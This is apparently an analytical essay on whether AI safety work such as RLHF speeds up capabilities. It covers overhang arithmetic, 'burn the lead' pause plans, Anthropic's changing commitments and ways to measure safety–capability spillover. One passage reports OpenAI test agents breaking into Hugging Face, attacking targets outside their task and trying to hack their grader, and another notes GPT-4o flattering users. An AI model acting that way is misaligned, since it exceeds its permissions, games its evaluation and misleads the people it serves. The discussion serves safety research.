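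A clean test would take one language model and change only the training method. Sydney may have differed from ChatGPT in its underlying model, its data and its access to the web, and Habryka was guessing how Microsoft had trained it. The episode is some evidence that imitation was riskier for a company than Christiano had suggested, but it can't show how much riskier. Habryka did at least specify a result that would count against him. He offered to bet that Sydney would still make substantially worse errors than ChatGPT if Microsoft tried to fix it with more supervised training and no RLHF.

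### Replaceable harm and irreplaceable benefit

Habryka also remembered people working on RLHF arguing earlier that the work would probably not happen without them. Christiano was now arguing that others would have done it anyway. If the same people used the first argument when discussing the work's benefits and the second when discussing its harms, they were applying a double standard. Habryka admitted that he might be misremembering what Christiano himself had said.

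Christiano answered that he had always expected somebody to develop RLHF, and that the benefit came from doing it early, so that alignment researchers could start on the next problem. It had little commercial value at the time, and he thought others would have done it "later when it mattered".

A hypothetical timeline shows that this answer is consistent. Suppose Christiano's team developed the method in 2017, others would have developed it in 2020, and nobody could make money from it until 2022. Alignment researchers would gain three years, while companies would gain nothing, because the method would have existed by 2022 either way. Developing a method early can therefore advance its benefit more than its harm, if alignment researchers can use it before companies can.

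The argument fails if others would have developed the method too slowly. If they would have done so only in 2024, for example, the earlier work gave companies two extra years of sales. Christiano thought such a delay unlikely, because John Schulman's team had built ChatGPT and Schulman would have found RLHF or something equally good on his own. Habryka was unconvinced, since Schulman was also motivated by safety and might have stopped if someone had argued forcefully that the work helped companies sell AI. Habryka wanted examples of RLHF teams with no connection to Christiano's. In 2026, Richard Ngo recalled that Schulman had presented WebGPT as alignment work. This supports Habryka's view of Schulman's motives but doesn't show that Schulman would have been persuaded to stop.

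The head start also has to be useful. Christiano had expected debate, and methods that break a hard task into parts, to start working in interesting ways on models the size of Curie, a mid-sized version of GPT-3. He conceded that he was wrong by "about 2 orders of magnitude", or a factor of roughly a hundred. Most of the follow-up work hadn't succeeded even with GPT-3. The argument against his impact that he found most compelling was that he could have waited for others to develop RLHF and meanwhile worked on approaches better suited to small models. In the invented timeline, three extra years are worth much less if alignment researchers can't use them until larger models exist. This seems more damaging to his case than the $10 billion, because his answer depends on the value of starting early.

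Another participant in the discussion argued that Christiano's work made no difference if others would have developed RLHF anyway, and did harm by advancing capabilities if they wouldn't have. Christiano replied that doing something sooner or differently still matters, and that a harm has to be weighed against the benefits. He is right on both points, but they don't establish that the benefits were larger than the harm.

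The same participant compared Christiano's reasoning with arguments for gain-of-function research, which makes viruses more dangerous in order to study them. Christiano thought most of the experiments he favoured carried little risk of that kind. But he agreed that people probably underestimate the risks of their own work, both because they are attached to it and because the least worried people choose to do it, so he considered outside oversight reasonable.

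He also thought his critics were wrong to focus on RLHF, because the strongest case that safety researchers had done harm concerned their role in training language models. But the two may be hard to separate. Dario Amodei, who had been Christiano's manager at OpenAI, later said that the whole reason for scaling up the models was that earlier ones weren't smart enough for RLHF. If Amodei remembers correctly, there might also have been less early scaling without RLHF, and the method's effect could be much larger than a comparison of finished chatbots suggests.

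### Which parts could anyone check?

Some commenters on Christiano's essay believed that GPT, the family of language models behind ChatGPT, had begun as an alignment strategy. Christiano replied that Google researchers had introduced the underlying design and that Alec Radford at OpenAI had added the training method for ordinary reasons. One of the commenters looked into it and agreed, so this factual question was settled quickly.

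Other parts of the dispute could be checked in principle. Some of Habryka's earlier conversations had taken place online, so people could reread them to see whether RLHF researchers had called their work irreplaceable. OpenAI could have trained one model with RLHF and another by imitation alone, then measured which users preferred and which was easier to provoke. That would have tested what Habryka called the likely crux, whether ChatGPT would have had a similar effect with supervised training.

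No such experiment could show what Google would have spent if ChatGPT had never appeared, or by how many weeks a billion dollars of spending speeds up AI development. Estimates of both depended partly on a general view of history. Christiano thought technology mostly follows from underlying conditions, and he thought Habryka saw more of it as contingent. They could have compared these views on older technologies, but neither did so in detail.

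Both had reasons to prefer their own answers. Christiano was judging several years of his own work, and Habryka had spent two years telling people that RLHF removed an obstacle to selling AI. But Christiano accepted a restated version of the $10 billion figure and corrected an error although this weakened his own case, and Habryka admitted the error. They behaved better than one would expect from the experiments on motivated reasoning, but this doesn't rule out bias. They moved closer together on the steps they could check, but each still favoured his original position when he had to guess.

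### The evidence since 2023

ChatGPT reached an estimated 100 million monthly users in January 2023. Habryka raised his estimate of its impact by 50% when he saw this figure. The success of ChatGPT and later chatbots shows that demand was enormous, which fits Habryka's view that RLHF had removed an important obstacle. It fits Christiano's view equally well, since he thought the public was bound to discover how good language models had become. The most useful evidence would be a leading chatbot developed without training on human preferences. One commenter suggested Character.AI, whose role-playing chatbots seemed to depend mostly on imitation, but wasn't sure whether the company had also used RLHF.

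The evidence on alignment is also mixed. AI companies have replaced many human ratings with ratings by AI systems, which often follow written principles. This supports Christiano's prediction that later methods would reuse the same ingredients. But training on approval can also teach a model to seek approval. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, because it flattered users. The company partly blamed a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Christiano had expected failures roughly like this and thought researchers would learn from seeing them in real systems.

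Safety training can also be easy to undo. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful for producing pandemic viruses. Nielsen concludes that much alignment work speeds up dangerous capabilities without protecting the world from people who misuse them. If so, the benefit of RLHF is smaller than the good behaviour of commercial chatbots suggests. Experts also disagree about whether AI could end humanity, and Nielsen calls explanations of that disagreement based on self-interest "too glib", partly because many prominent people who worry about the risk are making large financial sacrifices.

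Ngo claims that the people most likely to have launched something like ChatGPT in OpenAI's place also said they were motivated by alignment. If he is right, Christiano's estimate of a few days may be fair for how much one person sped up the arrival of commercial chatbots, but safety-minded researchers together may have sped it up by much more.

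## Does alignment research require building more capable models?

Christiano found that debate and similar methods needed much larger models than he had expected. Anthropic bases a general argument for building powerful AI on difficulties like this. If alignment researchers need very capable systems to work on, people who care about safety have a reason to help build them.

### What researchers learn from stronger models

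In *Core views on AI safety*, Anthropic gave debate and its own technique of training a model to follow written principles as examples of methods that work only on large models. The company admitted that this forced a difficult trade-off, because safety research might hasten dangerous systems, but careful researchers would make slow progress if they worked only with models far behind the frontier.

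Stronger models also misbehave in ways that weaker ones can't. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of a large group of agents (AI programs that carry out tasks on their own), the agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amodei (2026) recounts in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that they attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the program that graded them. He says the models of 2023 weren't powerful enough to act coherently as agents, so nobody could have observed this behaviour in them.

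Readers of *Confused why a "capabilities research is good for alignment progress" position* argued in 2022 about whether alignment research requires building more capable models. One compared ordinary capabilities research to trying out engine designs to see which run well. This reader said that each trial gives a few bits of information, but that understanding an engine requires opening it up and fitting sensors inside. Another replied that someone has to build the engine before anyone can fit sensors to it.

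That reply is right, but it doesn't settle who should build the more capable models. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous behaviour, investigated the Hugging Face attack without a frontier model of its own. Amodei now wants every leading company to give outside evaluators the kind of access employees have. If companies agree, people who don't build frontier models could do much of the research that needs them. They would still depend on the developers' goodwill and might not be able to change how a model is trained, so a safety team inside a company would keep some advantage.

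Needing capable models is also different from needing *more* capable ones. Amodei calls the current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into what can go wrong with AI. If he is right, alignment researchers already have plenty to study but not enough time to study it. He similarly says that an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

His reason for not wanting an earlier slowdown fits less well with what his company said at the time. He writes that a pause in 2023 made little sense because studying the alignment of that year's models was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But in 2023 Anthropic also published its argument that safety research needed frontier models. If his comparison is right, having the best models of 2023 can't have taught researchers much about the dangers that matter most. Anthropic could answer that it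 was developing methods it still uses, or building up the staff and income it would need later. Both defences are reasonable, but the second is about running a successful company and has little to do with what researchers could learn from the models.

### Does faster progress now mean slower progress later?

A separate argument for advancing AI now, the overhang argument, is that doing so keeps progress slower at the end, when alignment researchers most need the time.

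In the 2022 discussion, one critic said the crux was whether capabilities research now makes AI development more gradual. If it doesn't, the critic argued, speeding up is like putting every alignment researcher into hibernation for some years. The critic believed that existing hardware was already good enough for AI at human level or beyond, so once somebody found the right algorithms, no other bottleneck would slow development.

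Another reader there, using invented numbers, asked whether we would rather have ten years to work on alignment, with the right kind of AI to study only in the last two, or six years with it throughout. The answer depends on how useful the work is before that kind of AI exists. If a year of early work is worth half as much as a later year, the first option gives the equivalent of 8 × 0.5 + 2 = 6 later years, the same as the second. If early work is worth more than that, the ten years are better.

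Conjecture criticised the overhang argument in a 2023 essay, and the comments under it contain the most detailed exchange on the subject. The company argued that removing an overhang is no different from discovering a new capability. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. Conjecture said a small circle around the text game AI Dungeon had known the technique for years, and that models improved significantly once it became public and laboratories trained them to use it. Christiano replied that the technique caught on when models became capable enough to benefit from it. He said people inside the laboratories had discussed it many times, so the delay had made almost no difference.

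He also put numbers on his own position. Suppose people make AI look one year more advanced than it otherwise would. He thought it plausible that powerful AI would then arrive only half a year sooner, because investment, chips and trained staff take time to grow. Researchers lose a year of early time and get half a year back near the end. If a late year is worth twice as much as an early one, the two cancel out. More generally, let r be the share of the lost time that comes back, and v the value of a late year compared with an early one. Speeding up pays only if:

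r × v > 1

With r at 0.5, v has to be above 2. With r at 0.1, it has to be above 10.

Christiano guessed that faster progress had turned from helpful to harmful around the release of GPT-3 in 2020. But he thought it fairly likely that he would change his mind in hindsight, if it turned out that really good safety work began only once systems showed real dangers. Amodei's remark about bacteria implies that such work did begin only then.

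The value of r looks less certain than it did in 2023. Amodei says AI has advanced drastically faster since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI increasingly helps to build its successors. If progress feeds on itself like this, starting earlier brings the takeoff forward, and researchers get back less of the time they lost. Shortages of chips or money could still slow progress. Nobody in either discussion had a way to measure r.

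Conjecture drew an exponential curve to support its warning about slight increases in progress, but its mathematics was weak. A commenter pointed out that the "slight" increase on the graph equalled a third to a half of all the time remaining. On an exponential curve, a small increase in capability brings every later milestone forward by the same small amount of time. If capability doubles every year and somebody adds 10%, each milestone arrives about 50 days sooner, whether it was one year away or ten. A participant who shared Conjecture's worries agreed that the curve was no evidence for the warning.

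The same participant then proposed a stricter test, that closing an overhang is obviously good only if someone will almost certainly close it eventually and closing it early doesn't affect later investment or ideas. The commenter who had criticised the graph found this odd, since a rule against doing anything with a possible downside would rule out nearly everything. The participant withdrew the strict test and said instead that the lost time usually outweighs the benefit. Asked why anyone should believe that, the participant pointed to the money and prestige attached to capabilities work, and admitted to feeling tempted by wishful thinking. The critic hadn't found such incentives at two alignment groups, one at a university and one at DeepMind. This exchange was about who was likely to be biased, which couldn't help them estimate r or v.

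Another comment estimated that the harm from spillover in ordinary safety research is 1% to 10% of the research's value, with the commenter's best guess at about 1%. If so, avoiding 30% of possible safety topics would do far more harm than it prevented. The estimate doesn't cover work meant to make models stronger.

### Winning a lead and spending it

Some people think a safety-minded company should try to get ahead so that it can later pause. *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026) gives the clearest account of this idea. Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, would prefer a global pause lasting decades if possible, which he calls Plan A. Plan C is for a world where nobody manages to arrange one. The companies that take alignment seriously would get as far ahead as they can, then agree among themselves to pause for as long as their joint lead lasts. They would "burn the lead" on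 alignment research, using AIs on the brink of superintelligence (ability far beyond any human's). Just before a less careful rival catches up, they would release a superintelligence that they hope is aligned. Alexander calls this dangerous but finds it hard to think of anything better without a global pause.

The plan gives up ordinary months to gain late ones, as in the overhang argument. Suppose a careless company would reach superintelligence in 48 months without a safety-minded competitor, but in 42 months with one, because competition makes it try harder.

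| What the safety-minded company does | Ordinary months lost | Late months gained |
|---|---|---|
| Leads by 3 months and pauses for all 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Leads by 1 month and pauses for it | 7 | 1 |
| Leads by 3 months and never pauses | 9 | 0 |
| Leads by 3 months, pauses for all 3, and never made the rival go faster | 3 | 3 |

For alignment research to break even, each late month must be worth three ordinary months in the first row and seven in the second. In the last row, the company swaps three ordinary months for three better ones. The table doesn't show who builds the superintelligence. In the third row, alignment research has lost nine months and gained nothing, so the company would have to argue that it will handle superintelligence much more carefully than its rival.

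People disagree about how long the lead will be and how much time alignment needs. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, a long LessWrong critique, expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead to use up. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writes for the AI Futures Project that making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, and that America's lead over China is much shorter than that. Carlsmith (2026), in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, is more hopeful about handing alignment research to AIs, but points out that it still matters how much time the AIs have. One forum commenter thought the debate over these plans depended on how fast the chance of success rises with each year of lead that developers use up, and was helping to survey respected thinkers about it. If three months barely raise that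 chance, Plan C would help little even if a company carried it out in good faith.

The table's six-month speed-up is a guess, but critics have reasons to expect some effect of this kind. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that Anthropic induces others to race to superintelligence by racing there itself. Followers can also learn directly from the leader. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, argue that slowing American companies would slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to distil (train their own models on) and worse algorithms to steal. If they are right, a company loses part of any lead as it builds it, and it would be wrong to assume that China's pace would stay the same if American companies slowed down.

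Even a long lead is useless for this purpose if the company never stops to use it. Stopping would be hardest just when the plan calls for it, because the most valuable product in history would be nearly finished and rivals would be close behind. Zarkesh (2026), who led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic and left in 2026, describes this pressure in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*. Zarkesh believes the company's leaders are sincere, but anyone who thinks Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good has an altruistic reason to keep it ahead. To Zarkesh, the bar for decisions that risked falling behind seemed disturbingly high.

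Amodei (2026) says in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic hopes to start a "Race to the Top", in which rivals copy its safety practices. Anthropic doesn't describe its strategy as burning a lead, and Amodei says a Race to the Top doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. When candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies almost always then take more interest in the practice. If so, a leading company can do some good without ever pausing. CA23, though very critical of Anthropic, agrees that it has probably improved some competitors' safety practices and that commercial success helps it influence policy.

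Amodei concedes that a company does more to raise other companies' standards when it leads, and that leading also accelerates the field. He adds in a footnote that this "Race to the Top" still works to some extent when the company is behind. Mowshowitz picks up on the footnote because if a company can raise standards from second place, raising them is a weaker reason to be first.

### What Anthropic said and what it did

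One way to judge whether a company would give up some of its lead for safety is to compare its earlier statements about restraint with what it later did. A company may depart from those statements because the facts changed or because keeping to them became expensive.

In a 2022 podcast, Amodei said AI companies shouldn't be "racing ahead" or building models "way bigger" than those of other organisations. *Core views on AI safety* took a similar line the following year, saying that Anthropic generally kept capabilities research unpublished to avoid speeding up the field. Anthropic had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared, and had used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Launching first might have been worth a great deal of money, so the decision not to release Claude is decent evidence that the early statements were sincere.

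Then, in March 2024, the company released Claude 3 and announced that its largest version outscored GPT-4 on most common tests. In *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs*, rahulxyz (2026) contrasts the release with the podcast and recalls that LessWrong readers were confused at the time. The release didn't plainly break Amodei's word, because GPT-4 was a year old and outscoring it doesn't require a much bigger model. But Anthropic had once held back its chatbot, and now it was advertising the best one on the market. By 2024 Google, Microsoft and OpenAI were racing anyway, so Anthropic could reasonably think that holding back would achieve less than it had in 2022. It also needed customers and investors to pay for its next model. Either reason could explain the release. If Anthropic had written down beforehand how far it expected Claude 3 to push rivals, that estimate would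 help to tell which one did.

Zarkesh, who joined that October, describes how Anthropic's position gradually changed over a longer period. At first the company was unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. Later it aimed to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually it came to see pushing the frontier forward as desirable.

Incentives seem to better explain Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause training. Under a policy adopted in 2023, it had promised to pause if its safety measures fell behind its models' abilities. It now argued that if careful developers stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace. That argument applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic already had strong rivals and made the promise anyway. It may have hoped then that competitors and governments would adopt matching rules, and learned since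 that they wouldn't, in which case it changed its mind in response to evidence. But Anthropic could keep the promise easily while models were far from the dangerous abilities it concerned, and the company gave it up as its models got closer to them. The organisers of *The MisAnthropic Statement* count this decision among their reasons for calling the company unsafe.

Seven months later Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. Of all these changes, this one looks most like a response to evidence. His two stated reasons, the acceleration since the summer and the attack on Hugging Face, were both new. He also committed Anthropic to admitting outside evaluators immediately, without waiting for anyone else.

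Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that when Amodei made his proposal, Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. An agreed slowdown tends to benefit whoever is ahead, and Amodei himself says developers could take the extra time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". There was also pressure from employees. Lifland and colleagues report that over 1,000 employees of frontier AI companies had just signed an open letter asking the American government to support an international effort to make such pacing possible.

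Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies to people who think warnings about AI are a trick to raise share prices. He says the leaders of AI companies gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that experts with no company ties are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad. This is a good answer to the claim that Amodei invented the danger, but it doesn't explain why he asked for a slowdown in September 2026 after previously opposing one. Both the evidence and the incentives had changed by then, so his motives remain unclear.

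The company's conduct since then doesn't settle the matter either. rahulxyz complains that companies which had agreed to pace themselves then released models that beat their previous best. But Amodei had said that pacing doesn't mean halting progress, and Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, observes that no one knows what it does mean, so it is unclear whether the releases broke the commitment. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose a commitment that outsiders could check. Companies would disclose how they divide their computing power, an auditor would verify the figures, and the companies would then move some computing power from capabilities research to customers and safety. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a runaway acceleration in which AI improves AI, by a year. They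 think a year is probably too little to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use the time to agree on something more lasting.

In his November essay, Amodei proposed laws that would include a limit on how fast AI can improve itself. Soares, writing as So8res, had argued that anyone who sets out to build superintelligence must also do everything in their power to change the circumstances that supposedly force them to. Asking for laws that would bind your own company is the sort of thing you would do if you believed the race was forced on you. Amodei also wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. But he named no test result or incident that would convince it of this, so the decision would rest with people who have a great deal to lose by stopping.

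### The dispute over stopping alone

On 31 October 2026, Alexander published an essay against the idea that a company that fears AI should stop even if its rivals won't. He calls this idea SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", and it includes no plan for what happens if the race continues anyway. Its supporters also want worried employees to resign, which Alexander opposes too. His central claim is the counterfactual that if the companies that care about alignment drop out, they give up the lead that Plan C depends on and raise the chance of a global pause very slightly or not at all.

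Geoffrey Irving, the RLHF researcher, thinks Alexander argued against a weak version of the case for a unilateral pause. *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* (Irving, 2026) describes a pause that a company could reverse. The company announces that it has stopped training frontier models, and defines the pause so that it disrupts other work as little as possible. It moves the affected staff to alignment or to products. If others don't pause in response, it resumes training. The company would risk a few months of its lead, but it would spend those months on alignment research, which was the intended purpose of the lead.

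Companies could instead each promise to stop if the others do. Irving denies that this would be strictly easier to secure than a pause by one company, because a conditional promise requires a company to act on ambiguous evidence about what its rivals are doing, which companies tend not to do. He has a point, but his own plan has the same problem. Before it resumes, the company has to decide whether its pause is affecting the others, and staff who want to get back to work will find it easy to conclude that it isn't. Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, names overhangs among the ways restraint can backfire, and a pause like Irving's could create one.

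Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, accepts what he considers Alexander's best point, that a global pause may well not happen and that many of the futures that go well depend on Plan C. But he disputes the supposed trade-off between pushing for a pause and helping Plan C. He grants that Plan C would suffer if every careful company stopped for good, but says nobody is choosing between that and full speed. He expects that a reasonable amount of pressure to stop would help both plans, though he isn't certain. The two writers can both be right, because Alexander is judging the policy as if everyone adopted it, while Mowshowitz asks what a little more of it would do now.

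In *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, objects to the reasoning behind Plan C. He finds it far more thoughtful in tone than the open jingoism of some technology entrepreneurs, but says both lead in practice to the same position, that AI is dangerous and we are the good guys, so we should build it first. Buterin, who claims only medium confidence in these views, prefers rules that would make the world better if everyone followed them. A rule that the good side should accelerate fails this test, since each side thinks it is the good one. The objection also applies if three companies each race for a lead to spend on safety, because the race uses up the time each hoped to gain.

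Alexander answered that he had said repeatedly that he wanted a mutual pause first, and failing that, a pause among the companies most concerned about alignment. He was asking what to do if both fail. He thinks war is evil, but he wouldn't ask Ukraine to surrender unilaterally, or ask good people to desert its army. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes this reply and offers a different comparison. In it, drug cartels are arming themselves to overthrow the Mexican government, and a group of citizens starts arming itself to do so first, promising to arrest the cartels and then restore democracy. Pace asks whether a government that has just stopped the cartels should reward the citizens or arrest them too.

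The two comparisons make opposite assumptions about whether withdrawing would reduce the danger. If Ukraine's army stopped fighting, the invasion would still succeed, so the army's fighting isn't what endangers the country. The citizens' militia is a second threat to the government, and the country is safer if the militia disbands. Whether Anthropic is more like the army or the militia depends on what its rivals would do without it, and on whether it could lose control of its own AI. Lifland proposes testing part of this at the level of countries. He wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, followed by hard negotiation over an international slowdown. The pause would buy time and show China that the offer to slow down is serious. Development would resume only if China seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China.

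## Can the spillover from safety work to capabilities be measured?

Nobody can measure in advance how rivals would respond if an AI company stopped. It is easier to measure how much more capable a particular model becomes when researchers make it safer. The answer matters for a current dispute over teaching AI systems to reason more like philosophers.

### Testing a model before and after

In 2022 Hendrycks and Mazeika proposed that safety researchers show their safety gains to be roughly independent of general capability. Suppose a team trains a chatbot to admit when it doesn't know something. Its honesty score rises from 60% to 75%, while its score on a general knowledge test rises only from 70.0% to 70.2%. The team can then say it improved the balance between safety and capability. If the knowledge score had jumped to 80%, the honesty gain might be a by-product of a smarter chatbot.

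In an online discussion of this approach, one participant thought it would be a mistake to avoid all safety work that improves capabilities. A supporter replied that the goal was a better ratio of safety to capability, but that this ratio was a poor rule for choosing projects because researchers face uncertainty, competition and their own motivated reasoning. The supporter preferred aiming for minimal spillover and named several fields that produce hardly any, such as detecting hidden backdoors in models.

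A recent experiment comes close to what Hendrycks and Mazeika wanted. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) built AI agents that try to fix one fault in a model at a time, such as deception or flattery. Each agent searches the literature, proposes a training method and trains the model for about 30 minutes on a single chip, aiming to raise several safety scores while largely preserving general capability. Across ten faults, the best methods significantly reduced the bad behaviour, and they still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

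That is good evidence of low spillover into the trained model. It doesn't cover spillover from the agents, which other people could use to raise capability scores.

When a method raises both safety and capability scores, researchers need a common unit to compare the gains. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe a scale called nines of reliability, on which a 90% success rate is one nine, 99% is two and 99.9% is three. Suppose a method raises a safety score from 99% to 99.9% and a capability score from 50% to 60%. In percentage points, the capability gain is about 11 times as large as the safety gain. In nines, the safety gain is about 10 times as large as the capability gain. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no existing measure of AI capability has equal steps, as degrees Celsius do. A researcher who chooses the scale after seeing the results can therefore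 choose which gain appears larger.

### Correlating safety scores with capability

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, tested the benchmarks instead of the training methods. They suspected that many safety benchmarks mostly measure how capable a model is, so that a company could train a bigger model and advertise the higher score as safety progress. Their method has four steps:

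1. Collect the scores of many models on a set of capability benchmarks. For chat models they used 26 models and 12 benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense.
2. Rescale each benchmark so that its scores have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1.
3. Find the weighted sum of the scores along which the models differ most, using a technique called principal component analysis. This sum is each model's capability score.
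4. Calculate how closely the order of the models by capability matches their order on a safety benchmark.

A single capability score captured 70.8% of the variation among the chat models. It ranged from 4.85 for Mixtral 8x22B, a strong open model at the time, to −7.56 for a very small Qwen model.

The last step uses Spearman's rank correlation. For n models without ties, it is:

ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

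Here d is the difference between a model's capability rank and its safety rank. If the two rankings of five models match except that two neighbours are swapped, ρ is 1 − 12 ÷ 120, or 90%. A negative value means that more capable models tend to do worse on safety.

Ren and colleagues report that capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and they treat anything below 40% as low. MT-Bench, a conversation test then commonly used to measure alignment, had a correlation of 78.7% with capability, so by this measure it tracked capability as closely as the capability benchmarks did. Chatbot Arena, where users vote for the better of two answers, had a correlation of 62.1%. Both correlated about as strongly with the amount of computing power used in training.

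This is a fair criticism of anyone who presented a higher MT-Bench score as a safety result. But both tests measure which answers people prefer, or which answers an AI judge expects them to prefer, so it's unsurprising that scores are linked to capability. The models are also old by now. The more lasting suggestion is that makers of safety benchmarks should publish each benchmark's correlation with capability, because Ren and colleagues found that this correlation is hard to predict from verbal arguments. They warn that a low correlation doesn't make a benchmark good.

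The cause of the correlation is uncertain. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* includes the question of why benchmark scores are all correlated. The scores may reflect one underlying ability, or companies may work on many abilities at once. A company with a large budget can also pay for both a bigger model and more safety training, which would produce a high correlation even if neither affected the other.

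Philosophers have also disputed the definition of safety research behind the method. Ren and colleagues want it to mean research goals that are measurably separable from general capability. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) defends a simpler definition, under which a project is safety research if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Helping a self-driving car to recognise pedestrians would then count, even if the work also improved the car's vision in general. But researchers can easily claim this aim without having it, and work that sincerely aims to reduce harm can still advance capabilities.

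### A correlation is not an effect

A correlation across existing models, even if perfectly measured, can't show what a particular programme does. Suppose a new training method adds ten points to the safety score of each of the five models in the example and leaves their capability unchanged. All of that gain is safety progress, but the order of the models stays the same, so the correlation is still 90%. Conversely, a team could raise scores on a benchmark that has zero correlation with capability by using a method that also makes models far more capable.

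A before-and-after test avoids this problem, but it measures only changes in the model, not the research's effects on the wider world. According to Habryka, RLHF did most of its harm by making chatbots good enough to sell, which brought in investment. A capability benchmark would not have measured that investment. Hendrycks and Mazeika themselves list competition and safety culture among the indirect influences on risk, and they call it simplistic to demand that every project reduce risk directly.

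A measured spillover may also be harmless if rivals already have the technique or would have had it within weeks. So these tests can provide one part of a counterfactual argument, the size of the capability gain in a given model. Defenders and critics still have to estimate how many weeks of progress that gain represents and who else would have produced it.

### Should anyone teach AI to reason like a philosopher?

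In 2026 a group at Redwood Research and Anthropic took up a programme to make AI more capable at conceptual reasoning. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) defines this as reasoning about questions with little evidence and no practical way to verify an answer, so that people have to rely on argument. Much work on AI risk is like this. The group thinks that how early AI can do such work, relative to when it gains high-risk capabilities, is a major factor in whether people deal with the risks in time.

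Cooper and colleagues' index combines three benchmarks. The largest, with 60% of the weight, tests whether a model rates arguments as an expert does, and contains 1,461 arguments against 560 positions. Another tests whether a model's opinions are consistent, for example whether it ever gives "A and B" a higher probability than A alone. The third consists of decision theory questions. In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6 out of 100. Cooper and colleagues put the practical ceiling at about 91.

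We can write the case for the programme as a sum. Suppose it brings forward AI that can do good alignment research by *a* months, and dangerous AI by *b* months. Let *k* be the value of a month with such AI researchers, compared with an ordinary month. The programme turns *a* ordinary months into better ones and removes *b* of the better months at the end:

net gain = k × (a − b) − a

If k is 5 and a is 3, the programme gains the equivalent of 7 ordinary months when b is 1, breaks even when b is 2.4, and loses 3 months when b is 3. Defenders can therefore accept a good deal of spillover as long as having AI researchers is much better than having none. If k is only 1, the programme always loses b months.

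The LessWrong essay against differential acceleration, described earlier, gives reasons to expect a large b and a small k. If the same skills speed up AI development in general, b is large. k stays small until people trust AI enough to hand research to it, and current models still flatter and deceive. The essayist expects trust to be a tighter bottleneck than skill and would rather work on trust directly. This seems a strong objection to handing over research soon, though it is weaker against using AI for research that people still check.

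The essayist also suspects that defenders apply a double standard, because they tend to say that outsiders can easily improve conceptual reasoning but can hardly affect general capabilities. The essayist argues that these claims can't both be true if the skills overlap.

A commenter who had helped build a decision theory dataset replied with the example of Ainu, a language with very few living speakers. One of those speakers could probably make AI much better at debating ethics in Ainu, even though that skill overlaps heavily with debating in English, where an outsider could add almost nothing. The same might be true of philosophy. The example shows that the defenders' claims are consistent, but whether philosophy is as separate from AI research as Ainu is from English is a factual question.

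Defenders also have to show that companies wouldn't make the improvement themselves. Scores on the index have risen roughly linearly since late 2024, with no sign of flattening, and Cooper and colleagues loosely expect models to start reaching the ceiling of the main benchmark in about a year. Most of that rise must have come from ordinary progress. Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that the difficulty of evaluating automated research also arises in capabilities research and other sciences. If so, companies have commercial reasons to overcome it, and the programme's *a* may be only weeks. Defenders answer that companies will neglect this skill because good data is scarce and customers can't easily tell which AI is the better philosopher.

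The group has tried to limit the spillover. *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available* offers an early version of the data on request, for AI safety and related research. But Anthropic is a partner in the work, so at least one leading company still gets the results. The full public argument for the work also came after much of it was done. When the index appeared in August, Cooper wrote that posts making the full case would follow. Redwood Research's *Pioneering threat assessment and mitigation for AI systems* now lists one such post, which argues that alignment needs especially strong conceptual reasoning.

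### What is known about transfer

If training a model in philosophy also makes it better at AI research, b is larger. The essayist cites evidence that training on logic problems improved results on unrelated mathematics tests. A technique can also spread even when the skill doesn't transfer. The essayist's example is the prompt "let's think step by step", which began as a harmless-looking way to get better answers and helped to inspire today's reasoning models.

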